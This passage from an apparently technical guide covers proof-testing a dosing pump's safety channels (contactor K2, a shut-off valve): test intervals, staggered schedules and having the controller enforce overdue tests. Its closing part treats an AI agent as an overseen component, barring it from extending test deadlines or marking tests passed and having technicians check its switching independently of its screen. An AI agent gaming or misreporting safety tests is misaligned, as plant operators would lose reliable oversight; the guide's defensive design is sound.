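Testing K2 monthly gives most of the benefit of adding another contactor and testing both yearly. For the dosing pump, a monthly test seems reasonable because it interrupts only two doses. A plant that can't stop its process every month has a stronger reason to pay for a second channel.

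If there are two channels, the plant should test them at different times. Suppose it tests K2 every January and the shut-off valve every July. It would then discover an event that disabled both within six months instead of a year, provided that whoever found one fault also checked the other device. With the failure rates used above, this schedule roughly halves the probability that both have failed.

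### Who should run the test

People often put off manual tests. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the 2019 guide, recommends that the safety controller track these tests where technically possible. If a test is overdue, the controller should first give a warning. If nobody starts the test within a reasonable further period, the controller should put the machine into a safe state.

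On the dosing pump, this timer belongs in the monitor. The agent can suggest a convenient time for a test, but it shouldn't be able to extend the deadline or record the test as passed.

A technician who understands the circuit should run the test without relying on the agent's screen. As with other maintenance, different people should ideally work on K2 and the valve. If K1's cycle counter is next to the test button, the technician can read it on the same visit and check whether the agent is switching K1 more often than the designer assumed.
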